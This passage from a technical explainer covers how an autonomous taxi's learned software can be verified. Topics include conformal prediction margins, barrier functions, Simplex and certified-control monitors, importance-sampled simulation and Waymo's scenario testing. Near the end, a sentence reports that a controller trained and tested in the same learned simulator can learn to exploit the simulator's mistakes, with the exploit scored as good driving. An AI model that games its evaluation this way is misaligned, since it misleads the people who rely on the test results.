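where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that familiar and unfamiliar conditions give to any set of images. In this example, D is at most 0.3. No improvement to the detector can beat this bound, although a different sensor might, if its readings differ more between the seasons.

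Developers usually don't know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Any detector that doesn't flag everything accepts some images, and a new danger could produce only images of that kind. For example, the detector might classify the white roof of an overturned lorry as overcast sky. Such a detector therefore can't be guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar input without some assumption about how those inputs differ from familiar ones.

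With such an assumption, detection can be easy. A radar that reports a distance of −3 metres is clearly faulty, and so is a camera that sends the same image for ten seconds while the taxi is moving. A long series of inputs can also reveal a change that no single input shows. For example, one image of a dark street at 4 p.m. might come from a summer storm, but a month of such images suggests winter.

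### What remains possible for one system

An assessor has to judge only the system the applicant presents, not every possible controller, and the applicant can choose a design that is easy to verify. Undecidability does not rule out a safety proof for that system, but one may not exist. If a sound theory could prove the safety of every safe controller in Schilling and Zimmermann's construction, an algorithm could run each controller while searching for its safety proof. Eventually the run would show that the controller is unsafe, or the search would find a proof that it is safe. No algorithm can decide safety for all of these controllers, so some safe ones must have no proof in that theory.

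A certification authority can accept a verifier that fails to prove some safe systems safe, because it may refuse to certify a system without proof. It cannot accept one that sometimes approves a dangerous system, so engineers usually choose a sound verifier that always stops and sometimes answers "unknown". Soundness alone is of little use, since a tool that always answered "unknown" would also be sound. Engineers therefore have to design systems for which the verifier usually reaches a definite answer.

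Henzinger and colleagues identified a class of systems for which an algorithm can always decide which states are reachable. Each quantity in such a system changes at a rate within a given range, the system never compares quantities with different rate ranges, and a quantity's value resets whenever its rate range changes. The algorithm's memory use grows polynomially with the system's size, but its running time may grow exponentially.

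A timer can easily meet the reset condition, but a taxi's speed doesn't reset when the taxi starts to brake. Engineers could instead reset the modeled speed at that moment to any value in a range that is sure to contain the actual speed. The analysis would still be sound, but it would over-approximate more.

The controllers that ReachECO repaired have a finite number of cells and consist mainly of small tables, typically with six yes-or-no inputs and 64 stored outputs. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work in which such controllers performed about as well as conventional neural networks on difficult simulated tasks, including controlling a humanoid robot. At least on those tasks, making a controller easier to verify reduced its performance only slightly, whereas robust training noticeably reduces the performance of image classifiers.

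If the verifier still returns "unknown", the applicant can give it more time, divide the inputs into smaller regions, simplify the controller or ask for approval in a narrower operational design domain. An applicant who chose a design that no available tool can verify cannot reasonably blame undecidability for the lack of a proof. However, even a perfect verifier could not settle the main question about the taxi's pedestrian detector, which is whether it recognizes pedestrians correctly, because no formula defines "pedestrian".

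## Probabilistic bounds from data and safety monitors at run time

Since no formula defines "pedestrian", the taxi's developers can't prove that its software will detect every pedestrian or predict where each one will walk. But they can measure how wrong its predictions have been and keep a safety margin that is usually large enough to cover the error. They can also add a monitor that takes control away from the learned software when a crash becomes possible.

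### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to set a margin around the next prediction. Suppose one of the taxi's networks predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Its developers have recordings of 99 pedestrians that they did not use for training. They then take four steps:

1. Run the network on each recording and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
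2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres.
4. Program the taxi to treat everything within 0.8 metres of a predicted position as occupied.

The next pedestrian will be inside that circle with a probability of at least 95%, provided that nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones. When all 100 errors are sorted, the new one is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error.

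In general, with k recorded errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With fewer than 19 errors, a 95% guarantee would need an error larger than any on record, so the method gives no finite margin.

The argument works for any network and any pattern of errors. It requires only that the old and new errors be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed population satisfy this.

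### What the 95% means

The 95% is an average over, among other things, the choice of the 99 recordings. A set with too few erratic walkers gives too small a margin. There is about a 2.5% chance that the margin will cover fewer than 90% of future pedestrians.

The guarantee also averages over pedestrians. Suppose 90% of them are adults walking steadily, and the margin covers 99% of those adults. The margin could then cover only 59% of the children who make up the other 10% and still reach 95% overall. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) argues that an average guarantee alone is of limited use to a robot, because it does not help the robot choose between routes where its predictions are reliable and routes where they are not. A guarantee that held separately in each situation would be more useful, but the paper's method only approximates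 one.

A drive also involves many predictions. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) divide the allowed failure probability equally among the time steps. They tested this in a driving simulator, with a car crossing a junction among four pedestrians. A 5% chance of failure over 30 steps allows each step a 1-in-600 chance. With 1,500 recorded trajectories, the margin at each step is the second-largest prediction error recorded for that step.

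In one of 100 test runs, the car came closer to a pedestrian than the required distance, well within the 5% allowed. But the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this test, because each run lasted 60 steps rather than 30, the researchers used the smallest of several margins they had calculated, and they let the planner breach the margin when it found no other solution.

Margins grow with the length of the prediction and can become so large that no path is left, which roboticists call the robot freezing problem. Because of this, the car in the same test could not plan its whole drive in advance. It planned five seconds ahead and revised the plan twice a second.

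A 5% failure rate is far too high for a safety target, although a pedestrian outside the circle is not necessarily in the taxi's path. Reducing the rate to one in a million per prediction would take 999,999 recorded errors, and the margin would equal the largest of them. Conformal prediction therefore needs about as much data as the zero-failure test does to support a claim about rare events.

### When the new cases differ from the old

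The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. If the 99 recordings were made in summer, pedestrians hurrying over ice in January may stray from the predictions much more than 5% of the time, and the calculation does not detect this.

The taxi can even cause the shift, because people react to it. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who steps away from an approaching car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. A fixed margin of about 0.54 should have covered 90% of the pedestrian's paths but covered almost none. A valid margin was about 0.78. The safety guarantee no longer applied, although the failures were not collisions, since this pedestrian moves out of the way.

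Several corrections exist, and each has a price.

| Correction | How it works | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Enlarges the margin to cover all conditions within a chosen distance of the old ones | Somebody has to choose the distance, and the margin is larger all the time |
| Weighted | Gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new conditions | Needs a good estimate of how conditions have changed |
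| Adaptive | Widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a success | Limits only the long-run average of misses |
| Repeated recalibration | Collects new data after each change to the car's behaviour and adds an allowance for the next change | Needs a safe starting margin and a limit on how strongly people react |

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) switches to the adaptive method when a statistical test shows that new data no longer match the old. The miss rate then averages close to the chosen rate, but many of the misses could still occur together when conditions first change, such as on the first icy afternoon.

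Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use repeated recalibration. If r is the current margin, q the margin that the newest data support, and κ a measure of how strongly a change of margin affects other people's movements, the next margin is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

whenever q is smaller than r. In a simulation with small drones, r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it was about 1 metre. The margin is sure to settle only if κ is below one third, so here it did better than the theory promised. The simulation could not show that the correction prevents crashes, because the drones stayed safe under every method tested, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions.

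### Barrier functions

Conformal prediction gives the taxi a region to avoid, and a barrier function can keep it out. A barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The controller must choose commands that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is a constant greater than 0 and no greater than 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the system never leaves the safe set. This is the forward invariance defined earlier.

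For a taxi approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the taxi's speed and a is its braking deceleration, here 7 m/s². With γ = 0.1, each step may use up at most a tenth of this spare distance. At a constant 50 km/h and ten decisions a second, the taxi uses 1.39 metres per step.

| Spare distance (h) | Most it may lose in this step | Braking required |
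|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 m | None |
| 10 m | 1 m | About 2 m/s² |
| 0 m | 0 m | 7 m/s², a hard stop |

A safety filter applies this rule to a learned controller by replacing the proposed command at each step with the closest permitted one. The filter therefore leaves commands unchanged when there is plenty of room and gradually restricts them as the obstacle gets closer. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues added such a filter to a learned policy that flew a drone towards its goal without any knowledge of the other drones.

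The inequality guarantees safety only if engineers know how each command changes the state. A permitted command must also always exist, so h has to include the braking distance.

### LUCID

Engineers often have no equations for a system that contains a neural network and is subject to random disturbances. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025) describe the tool they present in *LUCID* as the first that can quantify the safety of such a system using only recorded data.

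Because random disturbances can push almost any system out of its safe set, LUCID calculates a lower limit on the probability of staying safe. It looks for a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- B is at most η in every starting state.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B rises by at most c per step on average, whatever the current state.

The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

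1 − (η + cT)

To see why, we can treat B as a danger score and hold it fixed once the system becomes unsafe. After T steps, the average score across runs is at most η + cT. Every unsafe run scores at least 1 and no run scores below 0, so the share of unsafe runs is also at most η + cT.

LUCID estimates the average change in B from pairs of consecutive states. The pairs must be independent, the starting states must cover the whole range evenly, and the recording must include every variable that matters. The controller cannot change after the data is collected. A simulator can supply such data easily, but a company cannot start a real taxi from thousands of random states, some of them unsafe.

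| Test system | State variables | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear system | 1 | 15 | 93.07% | 1 second |
| Barr₂, strongly nonlinear | 2 | 5 | 63.17% | 4 min 38 s |
| Barr₃, strongly nonlinear | 2 | 5 | 51.63% | 3 min 20 s |
| Car overtaking under a neural network's control | 3 | 5 | 53.66% | 93 min 56 s |

In ordinary simulations from selected starting points, the systems stayed safe about 95% to 100% of the time, so the guarantees are very loose. The clearest example is the linear system, whose state halves at every step with a little random noise added. The noise would have to be more than six times its typical size to make the system unsafe. The true chance of failure in 15 steps is less than one in a billion, but LUCID can guarantee only that it is below 7%.

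For Barr₂ and Barr₃, the guarantee applies to the model LUCID estimated from 1,000 samples, not necessarily to the system that produced the samples. LUCID can account for the difference by tightening the third condition, but this would lower the percentages further.

LUCID is also hard to scale. For the overtaking car, it checked a grid with 70 points along each of three dimensions, or 343,000 in total. Adding a fourth variable at the same spacing would raise the total to 24 million. The method advances what engineers can conclude from data alone, but a guarantee of 54% over five steps is too weak to support releasing a car.

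### Run-time assurance

Engineers do not have to prove that a learned controller is safe if another mechanism can always intervene to keep the vehicle safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to intervene. A safety filter adjusts the controller's commands, as in the barrier example, while the older "Simplex" design switches to a different controller.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists the architecture's three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them using a rule engineers must design for each system. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) give the Boeing 777 as an example in *Certified Control*. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a secondary one based on the older 747 keeps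 the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Engineers therefore compute the recovery region, which contains every state where this is possible, and the monitor switches when the system reaches the edge of that region. One method is to compute the reachable set while the vehicle is moving and switch if that set includes a collision.

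Zheng and colleagues stress that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. A taxi's fallback might only brake and stay in its lane, which makes it much easier to verify than software that can turn left across traffic.

Both designs have drawbacks, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). Safety filters can make the commands chatter, or change rapidly back and forth. The Simplex design is only as permissive as the region in which engineers have certified the fallback. If the taxi's fallback can stop within 21 metres but engineers can prove only that it stops within 30, the monitor has to take over at 30.

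*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports that developers often limit learned planners to higher-level choices, such as when to change lanes, and use conventional methods at the lower levels as a safeguard.

### A safe following distance

A switching rule for traffic has to include assumptions about other drivers, because the taxi could never join a busy road if it assumed the worst of everyone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety. The rules are meant to stop an automated car from causing a crash, but not to prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by others can't always avoid being hit.

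For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½αρ² + (vᵣ + αρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to α during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B.

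Suppose the taxi and the car ahead are both travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Let the response time be half a second, α be 2 m/s², b be 5 m/s² and B be 8 m/s². In the worst case, the taxi travels 7.2 metres before it starts to brake, by which time its speed is 14.9 m/s, and then needs 22.2 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 12.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore

7.2 + 22.2 − 12.1 = 17.3 metres

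If the gap becomes smaller than this, the taxi must brake at 5 m/s² or harder once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Under the stated assumptions, the taxi then never hits the car ahead, because the gap becomes unsafe before any collision, and at that moment the taxi still has just enough room to stop.

The result depends heavily on B, which the taxi cannot measure. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the taxi needs 19.7 metres, and in the worst case it would hit that car. Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly would raise the safe distance to 29.4 metres, and other drivers would constantly cut into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

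### An integrity check for aircraft landing

The following-distance rule is only as reliable as the taxi's estimate of the gap. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues at Stanford University and an Airbus subsidiary studied how a monitor could detect a bad estimate from a camera.

Their neural network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and gives an uncertainty for each coordinate. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners' known locations on the ground. The researchers trained three versions of the network on 10,093 images and validated them on 1,261 others. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, and the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The one they examined in detail slightly understated its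 uncertainties, so they suggest increasing them by about 20%.

A network can output a low uncertainty and still be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so the researchers adapted a check from satellite navigation. The program uses the estimated position to calculate where the corners should appear, and compares this with where the network found them. Four corners give eight coordinates, but position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two extra measurements can reveal an inconsistency. The system rejects the estimate if the sum of squared differences, scaled by the network's uncertainties, exceeds a threshold.

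In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both that far end and the correct near end, so the check rejected the estimate. The researchers then added the same error to all the validation cases, and the results were clearly separate from the normal ones.

This was a large error of a single type. The check gets weaker as the errors in the four corners become more alike. If all four shift together in a way that matches another possible position, the estimate is wrong but perfectly consistent, so the check cannot detect it. The researchers also say the method needs further testing on real-world images.

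### Monitors that share the faulty perception

If the taxi's detector misses a pedestrian, both the planner and a monitor that relies on the same detector will treat the road as empty. The monitor may then fail to brake even if its braking rule is provably correct. Jackson and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the Simplex design for cars, where perception is more complicated and more prone to error than control.

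One reply is to give the monitor separate sensors or different algorithms. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends this because copies of the same system can share its faults. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, with redundant sensing, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to meet a target of one death in a billion hours. Separate sensors do make the systems less likely to miss the same hazard, but the 100,000-hour figure assumes that they fail independently, which the earlier example of heavy spray makes doubtful.

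Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own perception can be simple enough to verify while also catching real dangers and avoiding needless interventions. For example, a simple lidar monitor that brakes when a tenth of the laser points show something nearby could miss a motorcycle, which may block fewer points than that. A much lower threshold would make the monitor brake for snowflakes, and software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is harder to verify.

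In their alternative, certified control, the main controller must send the monitor a certificate to continue driving. The certificate contains selected lidar points, which the sensor signs so that the controller cannot alter them. The monitor checks that every point is farther away than the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. Each point shows that the laser beam met nothing before reaching it, so if all three checks pass, nothing taller and wider than the gaps can be in the lane within the stopping distance.

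The controller can use any method to decide which points are snow. If it wrongly discards the points on a fallen branch, it leaves a hole in the certificate, and the monitor does not let the car continue. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and they proved by hand that the monitor was correct.

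Certified control also doesn't need a formal definition of "pedestrian". The monitor checks for empty space, which can be defined by a formula, so it doesn't matter whether the network recognises a person in an unusual coat. This is the most convincing reply to the shared-perception objection, but it covers only part of driving. The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss a tall, thin object that falls between the lidar points. It also cannot warn of a child about to run out from behind a van, because the space ahead is still clear. The method depends on a working lidar, and an end-to-end network may be unable to produce a certificate.

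### False alarms

A monitor that intervenes too often makes the vehicle useless, and frequent checks make this hard to avoid. At 30 images a second, a landing check that rejects 1% of good estimates would give a false alarm about every three seconds. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would mean rejecting only one good estimate in 108,000. With two extra measurements, an inconsistency would then have to be about 60% larger for the check to detect it.

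The stated uncertainties affect the balance in the same way. Harmless errors look serious and trigger more alarms if the uncertainties are too small, and real faults go undetected if they are too large. In Valentin and colleagues' formula, increasing every uncertainty by 20% reduces the test score by 31%, which implies that larger uncertainties make the check less sensitive. They nevertheless prefer slightly large uncertainties because they say these keep the check sensitive.

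Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from random noise, but each extra image delays the response to a real fault. It would also do little to reduce false alarms from lasting causes such as glare. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for certificates, which could tolerate a gap in the lidar points unless it persisted from one scan to the next.

### When stopping is dangerous

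Stopping can be dangerous, although most monitors for cars treat a stopped vehicle as safe. If the taxi brakes hard from 50 km/h for a paper bag, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of 21 metres, so one following at 15 metres will hit the taxi. Under responsibility-sensitive safety, that driver would be at fault, but the passengers may still be injured. A taxi that stops on a level crossing is in danger even if nobody is behind it.

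In certified control, a bug in the controller can also produce a bad certificate when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is harder to defend when the intervention itself is risky.

A vehicle can have more than one fallback. Jäger and colleagues' design calculates a recovery region for each of several trusted controllers during operation and switches between the controllers as conditions change. It kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. A taxi could similarly choose between braking in its lane and pulling over. Most existing monitors check only for immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to complete its route and stay out of restricted areas.

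Each additional fallback needs its own evidence of safety, and so does the rule for choosing between them. To pull over, the taxi must check for cyclists beside it, which brings back the perception problem that a simple braking fallback was meant to avoid. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so if the integrity check rejects the camera's estimate, the aircraft must either continue with another source of position or climb away and try again. Neither option can depend on that camera.

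## Simulation and scenario tests

Developers cannot send a real child into the road to test whether the taxi stops, and waiting for a child to step out by chance would take a great many miles of driving. They therefore run the taxi's software in a simulator, which supplies sensor data and calculates how the car would move. They can choose the tests in three ways, but with each they also need reason to believe that the results apply to real streets.

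### Replays, catalogues and searches

A replay reruns recorded driving with something changed. For example, if a test driver took over from the software, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo public road safety performance data* covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, mostly with a test driver on board, and counts 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 in simulations of this kind. Engineers can also run new software on old recordings, but the people in a recording don't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded car behind can hit the simulated car unless engineers replace its recorded motion with a model of a driver.

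A catalogue is a fixed list of scenarios. Engineers start with a general description, such as a car pulling out of a driveway, then set ranges for speeds and distances, and then choose exact values for each test. Every software version is run through the same tests, so developers can compare versions. But ten properties with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, so engineers have to pick a representative few.

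A search program can change the behaviour of other simulated road users until the automated car crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave such a program control of the eight cars nearest a simulated automated car and rewarded it for every crash. In one case it used three cars to box the automated car in. A search can find failures that nobody thought to list, but real drivers rarely work together to cause a crash, and the search doesn't show how often such a crash would happen in ordinary traffic.

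### Importance sampling

Estimating a crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes wastes almost every run, because nothing dangerous happens in it. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the number of runs needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of a crash. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimated rate takes about 100 crashes, however rare crashes are.

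Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a drive x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. After n drives in the altered traffic, the estimated crash probability is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 ordinary drives, and the taxi crashes in 1% of those drives and in no others. Its true crash rate is one per million drives, so random simulation would take about 100 million drives to produce 100 crashes. The engineers now make dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times more frequent, so that they occur in one drive in ten. In 100,000 drives, there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and the estimate is

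100 × 0.001 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁶

This is the correct rate, from a thousandth of the drives.

The method can also fail without visible signs. Suppose the taxi also crashes once in every 500,000 ordinary drives because low sun blinds its camera, with no cut-in involved. The true rate is then three per million, but there is an 84% chance that none of the 100,000 test drives includes such a crash. The engineers would again report one per million, with an apparent error of about 10%. Arief and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that omitting one type of failure can make the estimate far too low while the usual error statistics look good. They instead train a classifier to draw a boundary that, under certain conditions, contains all the dangerous situations, which gives an upper limit on the crash rate.

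Early applications to driving moderately reduced the amount of simulation needed. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system with learned perception on a simulated highway and was 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) needed 43 times fewer runs than random sampling.

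### A thousandfold speed-up

Feng and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, reported a much larger reduction in testing. In their test traffic, the other cars drive like recorded human drivers nearly all the time. A neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car nearby makes an aggressive move at each moment, and importance sampling corrects the result for the added aggression. Such a network is hard to train because little ordinary traffic is relevant to crashes, so the researchers removed the more than 99% of time steps when no crash was close.

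The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a 4 km highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
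| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware, drove on test tracks among virtual cars from a traffic simulator. The "ordinary traffic" column lists tens of millions of track tests, which is too many to drive, so those two speed-ups are based on calculated figures.

The simulated results are better supported. For the 400-metre highway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the crash rate matched the weighted rate from the accelerated traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the accelerated traffic, but the speed-up was only about a tenth of that because some crashes had much larger weights than others. The same traffic worked for a second driving model without retraining, which is useful to developers who change their software often. But training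 the network differently produced traffic that led to underestimates of the crash rate, the danger Arief and colleagues had described.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match those from ordinary traffic in the same simulator. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, the accelerated test will produce the same wrong estimate as ordinary simulated traffic, but in less time. The researchers varied only the traffic and the road layout in their experiments, and left weather for later work. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) has since applied the same training method to adaptive test environments. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 concerns the simulators themselves.

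### Waymo's attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a catalogue of test scenarios that Waymo uses, alongside other methods, to decide whether its software is ready for driverless service. In each scenario, another road user does something unexpected, such as jumping from the back of a delivery truck into the road. Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, a standard no real driver meets all the time.

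Waymo fitted the model's response times to recordings of attentive people in real crashes and near misses. The model responds sooner when the danger becomes obvious quickly. Waymo then simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and counts the best of the three outcomes, although a human driver would have to choose one maneuver.

The catalogue for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions than the model in each group, both overall and among those with a substantial risk of serious injury. Waymo gave the model faster responses in the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, which made those harder to pass. The software met the criteria, though Kusano and colleagues do not publish the collision counts.

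This result does not give a crash rate, because the catalogue does not weight scenarios by how often they occur. The catalogue also excludes sensor failures and includes relatively few situations that the model would handle easily. A taxi that drives into an overturned lorry in plain view might therefore pass, and Waymo relies on its other tests to find such errors.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) used crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police and other records without knowing what the reconstructions were for. Of 107 fatal crashes, 72 had adequate records and involved suitable vehicles and roads. The researchers replaced one driver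 at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

In 52 of these simulations, the software replaced the driver who set off the crash, and it avoided all 52 collisions. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) shows one case in which the original driver sped through a red light and the software stopped. Any competent software that obeys traffic law should do well on this part. In the other 39, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 collisions and made 4 less severe, and in the remaining 3 another car hit the car it was driving from behind.

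*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) then tested the attentive-driver model in the 16 conflicts where Waymo's software had needed emergency braking or steering. The model took over at the speed and position the software had set, so the comparison covers only the emergency response.

| In 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
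|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The difference of two collisions is weak evidence, because if neither driver were better, the two cases with different outcomes would still both favour Waymo a quarter of the time. The injury results are stronger, because the software had the lower risk in all six conflicts that the model failed to avoid. But as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, these were all crashes between human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, so they cannot include mistakes that only an automated car would make.

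### From the simulator to the road

Simulated sensor data has to resemble what real sensors would record. Waymo built most of its scenario catalogue from data recorded on a test track, and generates data for scenarios too dangerous or impractical to stage. Before starting driverless service in a new area, it repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft dummies as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Waymo also makes each part of the simulated software run nearly as slowly as it ever does in a real car.

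These precautions should make the simulator pessimistic overall. But it could still miss a real collision in one scenario and predict a false one in another, which would hide the miss in the total. Testers also cannot use soft dummies to check a high-speed conflict with a lorry.

Simulated road users also have to behave realistically. Waymo's catalogue does not estimate whether a taxi that swerves into the next lane would be in danger from a car already there, because that would require predicting the other driver's behaviour. The fatal-crash reconstructions leave out most of the surrounding traffic. Emergency manoeuvres may therefore look safer in these tests than they are. Feng and colleagues' simulated drivers do react, but they were trained on recorded traffic, which contains few examples of what people do in the last second before a crash.

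The hardest gap to measure is the scenarios that nobody listed. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed a takeover by a test driver and found that its catalogue did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues write that the catalogue converges on a representative set, but one review cannot show this. A series of reviews in which the share of new scenarios kept falling would be better evidence, though the rarest scenarios might still not have appeared.

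Developers sometimes measure coverage inside the neural network instead, for example as the share of neurons that the tests activate. Zheng and colleagues warn that these measures give only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to a vehicle's actions. Waymo (2026) describes its own world model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a large and varied set of videos. The simulator generates camera and lidar data, including for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction or send the simulated car down a different route from the recorded one. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurements of their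 accuracy.

This could help fill the gaps in a catalogue, but it makes the test circular. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that engineers can check a conventional simulator against physics and recorded data, whereas a world model can generate events for which no recording exists. It also learns mostly from the actions of the drivers in its training data. If they rarely swerved hard at 50 km/h, the model has little data for predicting what happens when the taxi does.

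The simulator and the taxi can also have the same gaps in their training data. If neither was trained on overturned lorries, the simulator is unlikely to produce one unprompted, and the taxi will pass the test without encountering one. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes systems in which one learned model is used both to train and to test a controller. A controller trained this way can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and a test in the same simulator will then count the exploit as good driving.

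Realistic images are poor evidence that a world model is accurate. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of 200 papers, notes that a video can look perfect and still show physically impossible events. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips in which each model had to generate video of a commanded manoeuvre.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
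|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video, in image features (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Clips that show the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error under half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video than Epona but was worse at following commands. Two models are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers also measured the manoeuvres with another neural network, which had an average error of 0.77 metres on real video. Even Epona kept to the commanded path for only about three seconds, which is too short to cover many traffic conflicts.

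Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a learned simulator:

1. Its output looks realistic.
2. It responds to the vehicle's actions.
3. Its developers state the conditions and length of time for which it is valid, and it refuses tests outside them.
4. Engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the vehicle's.
5. Results in the simulator predict results in the real world.

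A pass would count as safety evidence only at the fifth level and only within the stated conditions. These limits matter because, according to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), the performance of generative world models often drops sharply under distribution shift.

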